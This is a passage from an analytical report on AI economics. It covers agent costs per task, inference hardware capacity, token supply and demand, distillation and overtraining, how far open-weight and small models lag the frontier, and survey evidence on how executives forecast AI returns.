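A human engineer cost $120 an hour on the same chart. For GPT-5, increasing the task length 2.7 times, from 45 minutes to two hours, raised the budget from about $10 to $240. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, even at their cheapest points. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

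The weakest part is the step from horizons to dates. Ord compared models with longer and shorter horizons but, as he acknowledges, never plotted hourly cost against release date. The most expensive models were also OpenAI's, and the chart's cost estimates for o3 and GPT-5 were based on o1, an older and very expensive model. Ord suspected that the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 might be several times lower.

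A critic answered Ord in 2026 with a different calculation on METR's public data. For each model, the critic estimated the token cost of successful attempts at tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon, then divided it by the cost of human labour for the same tasks. The ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Among successful attempts, the ratio was also no higher for longer tasks.

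The critic then put a cap on spending. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which

chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap ≥ 50%

Without a cost cap, this horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. With caps from a quarter to a thirty-second of human cost, the doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months. Tight caps excluded some models, but enough others met them for the trend to continue.

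The two calculations differ so much mainly because they divide different costs by the same task length. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but on Ord's chart it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. The horizon is a statistical fit across all tasks, so expensive successes on tasks of four hours or more help to raise it. Ord's method therefore divides the cost of a four-hour job by a horizon of under two hours. The critic estimates that this overstates the typical hourly cost 9- to 64-fold, depending on the model, which is enough to create a false trend or hide a real one.

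The critic's figures are biased in the other direction. Models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks, so the median cost of a success is a poor guide to the cost of a typical attempt. Including the failures raised the ratios for several reasoning models. The critic also had to assume equal numbers of input and output tokens, because the data gave only totals, and compared models that METR had run with different software around them. None of these problems would obviously make the trend look flat if it weren't, and the critic had data on more and newer models than Ord did.

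The critic's measure is better for a company deciding whether to give work to an agent, because the company pays for the tokens it uses, can stop an attempt that gets too expensive, and can try again. If every attempt costs 3% of the human price and half of them succeed, a success costs 6% on average. Finding out which attempts succeeded could easily cost more, since an engineer who spends ten minutes checking an hour's work uses 17% of the human price.

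Ord's figures show how large a budget a model needs to reach its best performance. Anyone who wants to reproduce a headline horizon in a product has to allow that budget, even though most tasks won't use all of it.

Neither calculation applies to a service with a fixed budget per answer. If human labour costs $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 of human cost allows 12.5 cents for a two-minute task and $7.50 for a two-hour one. As horizons double every three months, the amount allowed for a task at the horizon also doubles, growing 16-fold in a year. The employer with the $12 task can accept the higher spending because a longer task is worth more, but $1.29 is already 258 times the free chatbot's budget for an answer. The $20 subscriber could run seven such tasks a month and nothing else.

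### Measuring the chips that run agents

FLOP per second is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run. Bandwidth also matters, as it does in a phone, and memory capacity limits how many long conversations the chip can hold. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents differ so much in their needs for arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity that data centres will have to combine several kinds of hardware.

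In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index to replace the simple count. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Jason Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to chip sales and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore grew 1.8-fold over the year, largely because newer chips have better memory and connections.

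Nvidia claims much larger gains for its latest generation. Koparkar reports the company's own measurements, in which a rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips does up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as the same number of GB300s and produces tokens at a thirty-fifth of the cost. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that 72 Vera Rubin chips were only 95% faster than the GB300 in that September's MLPerf tests, the industry standard. MLPerf's result is for speed, though, not work per megawatt, and SemiAnalysis points out that ordinary benchmarks with fixed text lengths miss the reuse of earlier text that agents depend on. Still, "up to" 30 times is a vendor's best case, and a buyer shouldn't expect it across a whole service. Better software also made Nvidia's chips up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round of MLPerf.

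*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents all this hardware could run. It starts from projected shipments, from 2025 through 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It converts these shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiplies that number by how many agents each chip can run at once.

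With today's most capable models, data centres could run enough agents to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Agents running day and night work 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for an employee, so this corresponds to roughly 33 to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The choice of model changes the result at least elevenfold, which is equivalent to more than two years of growth in raw computing power at the recent rate. Slow construction of data centres could delay reaching any of these numbers.

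### Demand for tokens

A service's budget buys fewer tokens if other customers bid up the price. Epoch AI compared supply and demand in May 2026. If every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 had run a model like Kimi K2.6, they could have generated 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for requests with 25,000 tokens of input and 500 million for requests with 128,000. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI expects the total to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

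Demand seems to be growing faster. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and so has one estimate of the total for all providers. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long.

But the world was still far from using all of its capacity. All providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, they generated about 570 million output tokens a second, or a thirty-fifth of what the chips could have generated for such requests. With demand growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the gap would take a little over three years to close. This calculation overstates supply, because companies also need these chips for training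 and research.

Epoch AI's case for an earlier shortage depends on heavy use by software engineers. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Roughly 14 million developers use AI every day. If all of them used it as heavily as people at these two companies, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With very long inputs, the chips could generate only 500 million a second.

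The upper figure is hard to believe as a forecast of paying customers, because fourteen million people spending $300 a day would cost their employers over $4 billion a day. The lower figure is more plausible, and the growing length of agents' tasks also supports it. Anthropic's limits at busy hours and the rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026 also suggest that supply is tight for the best models. As of mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

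Li and Bye consider the opposite danger, a glut of computing power. If only a fifth of the computing power in their estimate earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. To sell all that output for $1 trillion, they would have to cut prices by 62% to 81%. Such a cut would not be unusual, because the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling fast. A shortage in 2026 could therefore be followed by a glut in 2028. A service that runs on rented chips would be worse off during the shortage and better off during the glut.

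### The right yardstick

Moore's law underestimates how fast these products can improve. If the free service keeps the same model and spends half a cent on each answer, 49% annual growth in hardware price-performance would raise its 1,250 tokens to about 1,860 after a year. The gain may be larger for agents. Multiplying 1.49 by the extra 1.8-fold capacity per unit of arithmetic gives about 2.6-fold a year. This figure is rough because the 1.8 covers a single year in which a new generation of chips arrived. The service can also switch to a better model. The price of achieving a fixed benchmark score falls by an estimated 5- to 13-fold a year, which is a better starting point for predicting what half a cent will buy.

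The growth of frontier training compute overstates progress in the free service and is a poor guide to progress in the paid ones. Providers can charge more per job for an agent that does longer jobs, so its compute budget grows with its ability, and business customers can keep up with the best models fairly closely. The free user's budget of half a cent grows only if advertisers pay more. During a chip shortage, the gap between free and paid services would widen, because a software company can outbid the provider of a free chatbot for the same chips.

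## How far behind the best models a limited budget stays

A phone's memory or a budget of half a cent per answer limits how large a model a product can run, but not how much compute the developer spends on training that model. This is the main objection to the idea that slow hardware holds products back. A company can use a huge data centre to improve a small model, by training it on more data or using a larger model as a teacher, and then send it to millions of devices.

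### More data for a model of the same size

Overtraining means training a model on more than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. It makes sense for a model that has to stay small, because the extra tokens improve it without raising the compute it needs to run.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from September 2024, has 32.5 billion parameters. Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, or 554 per parameter, according to Epoch AI. The table compares it with two hypothetical models trained at the Chinchilla ratio, one of the same size and one with the same training compute. The last column gives the reducible loss, the part of the prediction error that more parameters or data could remove. In the scaling law given earlier, it equals A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β. The constants come from a 2024 refit of the Chinchilla data by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (A = 482, α = 0.348,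 B = 2,085, β = 0.366).

| Model | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP per token when running | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5 billion parameters, Chinchilla ratio | 650 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.135 |
| 171 billion parameters, Chinchilla ratio | 3.4 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.113 |

Overtraining a model of this size takes 28 times as much compute as training it at the Chinchilla ratio, but it closes about three quarters of the gap to a model that costs five times as much to run.

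This method can lower the loss only so far, because more data shrinks only the second term of the formula. With 32.5 billion parameters, the first term stays at 0.106 however long training lasts. Ten times as many tokens would lower the reducible loss only from 0.135 to 0.119. These figures are approximate, because the constants come from smaller models trained on much less data, but they suggest that developers have already achieved most of the gain from extra data. Tokens per active parameter in open-weight models have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and are now about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

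### Learning from a larger model

Strictly, distillation means training a small model to copy the probabilities a large model gives to each possible next token, but people now also use the term for training on text the large model wrote.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using Qwen2.5 models as students. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). For the 32.5-billion-parameter student, the arithmetic is:

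- writing the text with R1: 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion = 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP;
- training the student on it: 6 × 32.5 billion × 4 billion = 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The total is about 0.03% of the compute that Alibaba had already used to train the student. Most of the cost of a distilled model comes from the student's original training and from the teacher, which somebody else may have paid for.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
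|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student keeps most of R1's ability but needs about a twentieth of the memory, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest would fit easily on a phone and still does well at the easier mathematics, but its science score is closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to R1's score.

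How much compute distillation saves depends on what the student model has to do. Epoch AI finds that it reduces the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several but doesn't eliminate it. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills.

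### The lag on a gaming card

Distillation can't start until the teacher model exists, so a small model that depends on distillation will always come later. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured this delay for models that run on one high-end gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. It can hold a model of up to 40 billion parameters at about 4 bits each, with room for a conversation of 8,000 tokens.

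For each of four measures, Epoch AI fitted one line to the scores of the best models that fit such a card and another to the best models of any size. The average distance in time between the two lines was:

- Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks: 6.3 months;
- MMLU-Pro, exam questions from many subjects: 7.3 months;
- GPQA Diamond: 7.4 months;
- LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers: 12.4 months.

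LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, is a typical case. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

The lag is longest when people judge the answers. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, which would make the true lag longer than benchmarks suggest. However, small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, while frontier models were gaining 80.

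The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, allows a rough update. In scores that Epoch AI collected up to August 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 136.8 at its release in August 2025, about the same as the best model eleven months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which also fits the card, got 145.0 in April 2026, just above the best model a year earlier. So on this index the lag was about a year both times. The scores are uncertain by several points, enough to move the lag by a few months, and the index may leave out the best small model. For example, Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 27B, which is smaller than the 35B-A3B, beats it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index.

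That community article follows the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. Over those two years, the top score on the Artificial Analysis index among open-weight models it could run rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as more than twice the pace of Moore's law, but the comparison means little, because a model that scores 20 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 10. The scores also come from full-precision versions running in data centres, and the compressed copy on a laptop typically scores one to three points lower. Even so, the laptop's owner gained a great deal from better models and hardly anything from extra memory.

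### From a gaming card to a phone

A gaming card is a poor proxy for a phone. The RTX 5090 has four times as much memory as an iPhone 15 Pro, reads from memory 35 times as fast, and draws up to 575 watts. Apple's on-device model has 3 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the number the card can hold.

Tencent's Hunyuan-4B is closer to the size a phone can run, and how far it lags behind the best models depends heavily on the test. In August 2025 it scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about what the best models had reached eleven months earlier. But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, which puts it more than 20 months behind. One likely reason is that a model with 4 billion parameters can learn to reason through a problem but has little room to store facts.

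Long reasoning is also slow on a phone. At 4 bits per parameter, the iPhone's memory limits this model to about 23 tokens per second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take over seven minutes. On the gaming card, long outputs leave less memory for the model. Epoch AI estimates that a 20,000-token output needs 15 GB for the conversation alone, which would cut the largest usable model from 40 billion to about 25 billion parameters.

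### Open-weight models of any size

For a service that runs on rented chips, the best open-weight model of any size is the more relevant comparison. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. An earlier edition of the analysis had put the average at three months.

The lag is short partly because of how Epoch AI measured it. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no closed model was significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model could count as caught up even with a lower score. Requiring the open model to score higher lengthens the lag to six months. A newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3 in July 2026, roughly where the frontier had been five months earlier.

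Results for particular skills are mostly similar or a little worse. Epoch AI found lags of six to seven months in hacking tasks and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. The model matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks, but only one from the previous November on longer tasks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier tests.

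In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles, as a leading company jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then work out how to copy it. Open-weight developers needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the first reliable agent. These figures measure the time taken to match a fixed target, and the best models had improved by then.

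Benchmarks probably overstate how good open-weight models are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 beat it on the tests they chose. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

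Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and an index can't include a model that no outsider has tested. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Measuring the lag behind GPT-4 from the end of training instead of from release would add about seven months, minus the open-weight developer's own delay between training and release. If leading companies withheld models more often, the lag could grow, because other developers couldn't use the withheld models' outputs to train their own.

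### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why wider access to AI need not weaken the leaders. In their model, money buys compute and compute produces performance:

performance = f(h(investment))

Here h converts dollars into FLOP, and f converts FLOP into performance. Hardware progress improves h and better algorithms improve f. These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment achieves higher performance each year. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they reach new abilities first and keep their lead while older abilities spread.

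Their model becomes more concrete with numbers. Suppose hardware and algorithms together make each training dollar 4.5 times as effective every year (1.49 × 3). A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget then reaches the leader's present level in

ln 100 ÷ ln 4.5 = 3.1 years

This lag stays constant if neither budget changes. But Pilz and colleagues note that leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. If the leader's budget grows 3.5-fold a year and the follower's stays fixed, the follower needs 1.8 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. The lag then grows by more than five months every year.

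Open-weight models have fallen behind much more slowly than that. Epoch AI measured their lag in two periods whose midpoints are about 21 months apart. By the formula, the lag should have grown by over nine months between them, but it grew by one month. Open-weight developers have raised their own budgets, and they can learn from the leaders' models and methods. Pilz and colleagues discuss both possibilities, but their basic model assumes that each developer has a fixed budget and has access only to the models it trains itself.

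Leaders can also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing there. But in trading or a lawsuit, even a small advantage over an opponent may decide who wins.

### Do small budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that diminishing returns will bring "meek" models, those with small budgets, close to the frontier. They start from a scaling law for models that divide their training compute C well between parameters and data:

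loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

The meek developer spends $1,000 on each model, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP at the start. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold. The frontier starts with the same budget but raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years,

difference in loss = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155 × t) − 14^(−0.155 × t))

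Both terms shrink towards zero. The frontier model's term shrinks faster at first, which opens a gap. Once it is nearly zero, it can hardly shrink further, and the meek model catches up.

| Years after equal budgets | Frontier's advantage in compute | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.12 |
| 3.3 (the peak) | 70× | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000× | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion× | 0.01 |

By the twentieth year, a frontier run would cost about $110 trillion, roughly what the whole world now produces in a year. Spending would have to slow long before that, so the gap would narrow sooner. The timing also depends on the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older scaling law, the gap peaks after nine or ten years instead of 3.3.

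A second calculation fixes the user's budget per token instead of the training budget. If the frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year at the Chinchilla ratio, its model size grows only √5-fold, or 2.2-fold. If the model size a user can afford grows faster than this, the user will eventually be able to run the largest model. Gundlach and colleagues assume, based on falling prices, that the effective size a user can afford grows ninefold a year, so their user catches up quickly. Hardware alone wouldn't be enough, because price-performance rises only 1.49-fold a year and software would have to contribute another 1.5-fold to keep pace. On a phone whose memory bandwidth rises 19% a year, software would have to contribute 1.9-fold. These thresholds are well below ninefold, but a gain measured from benchmark prices may not apply to every ability, and a user can't run a model that its developer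 keeps private.

Their evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply by May 2025. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. The gap on MMLU-Pro would probably narrow anyway as the best models approach full marks, even if it didn't narrow on harder tasks.

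### Does a small difference in loss matter?

The conclusion depends on small differences in loss being unimportant. A difference of 0.09 means that the better model gives the actual next token a probability about 9% higher on average. That sounds minor, but Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how many tokens an ideal judge would need to tell which model predicts text better. With a 5% chance of error, the number is

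2.65 ÷ difference in loss

After ten years the judge needs about 30 tokens to tell the models apart, and after twenty about 220. Real readers would need more, but 220 tokens is only a couple of paragraphs, and an agent may write many thousands. By this measure, the models stay easy to distinguish for much longer than the word "convergence" suggests.

Average loss can also hide where two models differ. Most tokens are easy to predict, and both models will get them right. If the better model gains mainly on the few tokens that complete a calculation or a line of code, it could get the whole answer right where the other model fails, even though their average losses are almost the same. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, using arithmetic as their example.

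Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long task. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models keep their advantage longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row, though they tested at most five.

Their scaling law also assumes that models keep learning to predict the same kind of human text. They say they are uncertain about models that learn by reinforcement or from their own output, as the best ones now do. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 before. Progress at the frontier would not be expected to speed up if returns were nearly exhausted. The argument for convergence is convincing for short tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as sorting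 messages or answering common questions, but weak for agents that work for hours.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

The two measures are easy to confuse. If a cheaper model stays a fixed time behind the frontier, the gap in capability is

gap = lag × speed of the frontier

A one-year lag meant a gap of 6 ECI points at the older pace of 6 points a year, and means a gap of 14 at the newer pace. The best model was 10.7 points ahead of gpt-oss-20b when that model came out, and 13.5 points ahead of Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B eight months later. The measured gap grew, as expected at the faster pace, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

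The difference is larger for abilities that grow exponentially. Suppose the best agents can do tasks that take a person two hours, that this length doubles every three months, and that a cheaper model is always a year behind. The cheaper model can then do tasks that take a person seven and a half minutes. A year later it can do two-hour tasks, but the best agents can do 32-hour ones. A buyer who needs two-hour tasks done waits a year however wide the gap becomes, but a company that uses the cheaper model while its competitors use the best agents falls further behind them in the work it can take on.

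## From the best models to product forecasts: the argument tested

A company planning a product for 2029 has to guess how good the best models will be by then and how much of that improvement will reach its customers. People have disagreed about the first question since OpenAI published its compute trend in 2018, because the same trend can support a hopeful or a gloomy forecast.

### Two readings of the 2018 trend

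OpenAI took the doubling of training compute every 3.4 months as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". It thought the growth could last several more years because start-ups were designing chips for AI, and because the largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars while the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It thought even a reasonable chance of rapid gains was enough reason to start work on safety and misuse.

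Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the opposite conclusion in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*. He argued that people already had a view of how fast AI was improving, so if compute had grown much faster than they realised, each increase had produced less progress than they thought. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last, since Carey had shown that it would soon become too expensive to sustain. Progress would therefore slow before long, while AI was still disappointingly limited. Garfinkel compared this with drug research, where spending has grown exponentially without any rise in the number of new drugs, which is not seen as a reason for optimism.

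Garfinkel saw one way to defend the hopeful reading, which depends on three claims: researchers know roughly how much computing a human brain does, AI projects will soon have that much, and having it is nearly enough to match human abilities. If all three were true, faster growth in computing would mean that AI matched human abilities sooner. He thought it very hard to make a good case for all three.

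The 2019 post *On AI and Compute* tried to answer him with a simple equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

If compute turns out to be ten times higher than people thought, and they know exactly how capable AI is, then its algorithms must be ten times worse than they thought. If they know only roughly how capable it is, AI may be more capable than it looked. The post's author agreed that the natural first step was to lower the estimate of the algorithms, but thought the total amount of compute mattered more. A brain doing 10¹⁶ operations a second would do about 10²⁵ in 18 years, and the author expected an AI project to use that much compute within five years. GPT-4 passed that amount in 2023, a year early. In 2025, Grok 3 passed a second threshold of about 10²⁶ operations, or 300 years of brain time, which is how long a person would need to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero had.

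These marks are a poor guide to ability. The same method placed AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, level with a blackbird, but a commenter pointed out that a blackbird copes with the real world and gets only one chance to learn what will kill it.

By late 2026 the best models were far more capable than any available in 2018. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026), says Anthropic's latest public model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that are hard to describe. The same model has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. In September OpenAI described how much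 of its AI research it had automated, and it has admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's advice to prepare was therefore sound, although the trend behind it ended almost at once. The largest training run grew about 6,700-fold in the nearly nine years from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, if we use OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero's compute. At the old pace, that growth would have taken less than four years. Garfinkel was right that the growth couldn't last, but the results have not been disappointing. Developers have built systems that few people expected so soon, using far less compute than the trend had projected.

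His reasoning is still useful for products. Suppose the best models gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index while their effective compute grows 15-fold (5 × 3). Each tenfold increase then adds about 12 points. A product on a fixed budget, with effective compute growing 4.5-fold (1.49 × 3), would gain about 8 points a year. A forecaster who didn't know that frontier budgets were growing would attribute all 14 points to better chips and methods and promise customers nearly twice the progress they would get. The real error is probably smaller, because small models also learn from large ones.

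### The premises about computing

Slow growth in computing power per dollar is a sound assumption when forecasting cars and phones, but it understates progress in data centres, where the capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power.

The training compute of the largest runs grew fivefold a year, at least until 2025. But the most capable models have often used much less compute than the largest run of their time. They improved through better data and reinforcement learning as well as compute, and a developer can cheaply pass much of that improvement on to a small model. So although money explains most of the growth in training compute, it may explain much less of the progress people noticed.

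The premise that products can't match the growth in spending on the best models has held up well for devices. Online services pose a problem for the argument because their customers may not need the most expensive model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Claude Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks. Mowshowitz finds it no better for most purposes than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. Both remarks confirm that many buyers won't pay for the best models, but they also suggest that those buyers lose little by using cheaper ones.

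### Which models people watch

The argument also depends on people judging how fast AI is improving by the models with the most money behind them. News coverage does favour these models, and it usually leaves out the resources a result required. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model uses a computer. According to OpenAI, the model took roughly 40 minutes per task. Anyone who remembers only the score will expect too much of an assistant that has to answer in seconds.

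AI companies also shape expectations directly. In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor complain that journalists and most other people defer to industry insiders. They think private knowledge puts insiders at most a few months ahead of the public, which hardly matters in a three-year forecast, while insiders have strong commercial reasons to promise a lot. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who promoted larger models while OpenAI needed to raise money for them and became doubtful after starting a company with much less capital.

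However, most people's experience of AI comes from the cheap models behind free services. Executives have little experience of any kind. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A person who knows AI mainly from a free chatbot will tend to underestimate the best models, which is the opposite of the mistake the argument predicts.

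Some progress has also become hard to see. Epoch AI reported in December 2026 that American adults could spot images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. That is barely better than guessing, so they would hardly notice if the next generator were more realistic.

The premise is therefore plausible for people who follow AI news closely, including many who run technology companies, but doubtful for most other managers.

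### Whether firms forecast from the frontier

Someone who follows the best models may still plan a product based on its own past results. The argument holds only if firms extrapolate from the progress of the best models, and surveys of executives test this indirectly at best.

IBM's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) has the clearest comparison of plans with results. IBM and Oxford Economics asked 2,000 chief executives about the main purpose of their AI investments, and IBM had asked chief executives similar questions in the two previous years. The table shows the share who chose growth, rather than saving money or running trials.

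| Survey year | Year asked about | Share choosing growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2026, forecast | 49% |
| 2025 | 2026, forecast | 15% |
| 2026 | 2026, result | 10% |
| 2025 | 2030, forecast | 55% |
| 2026 | 2030, forecast | 72% |

The forecast made two years ahead was far too high, while the one made a year ahead was nearly right. Executives lowered their expectations for 2026 as it approached, but they have raised their expectations for 2030. The comparison is seriously flawed because "advanced AI" meant generative AI in the 2024 question and AI agents in the 2026 one. A company that was growing thanks to a chatbot but had no agents might have counted as a success under the first definition but not the second.

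Other surveys found similar disappointment. In IBM's 2025 study, reported by APMdigest, chief executives said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return and only 16% had spread across the whole company. Most organisations in a 2025 Deloitte survey needed two to four years to get a satisfactory return from a typical use of AI, compared with the 7 to 12 months that companies usually expect from new technology. In January 2026, Tech.co reported that 56% of the roughly 4,000 chief executives in a PwC survey had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), 60% of chief executives had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they were worried about errors, although nearly all expected AI agents to bring measurable returns that year.

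That last expectation may have been close to right. In *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution*, written for the consultancy BCG, Seppä, Berthion and colleagues (2026) found that by July nearly nine in ten chief executives saw some benefit to costs or revenue from AI. This was a low bar, since a small saving in one department was enough.

None of these surveys shows where the forecasts came from, but the answers Yotzov and colleagues collected suggest that most firms don't extrapolate from the frontier. About nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years, and about 60% expected no effect on productivity in the next three, according to TechRadar's *Is AI at work actually helping?*. The average forecast was a productivity gain of 1.4% over three years, which implies an average of about 3.5% among the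 other 40% (1.4 ÷ 0.4). Frontier training compute would grow 125-fold over the same three years at its recent rate.

American finance chiefs are somewhat more positive. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that they reported productivity gains on average and expected more. But *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes most firms' use of AI as shallow, consisting mainly of subscriptions.

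All these surveys are only weak evidence about forecasts for cars, phones and free services, because a firm that subscribes to a chatbot for its office isn't forecasting what its own product will do. The clearest missed product forecasts are still those for Tesla's self-driving and Apple's Siri, and the limits of the computer in the car or phone don't fully explain either delay.

### The best models at ordinary work

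If tight computing budgets caused most of the disappointment, firms that pay for the best models should get roughly what they expected. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, below the 100% Epoch AI wants before it hands a task over completely (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

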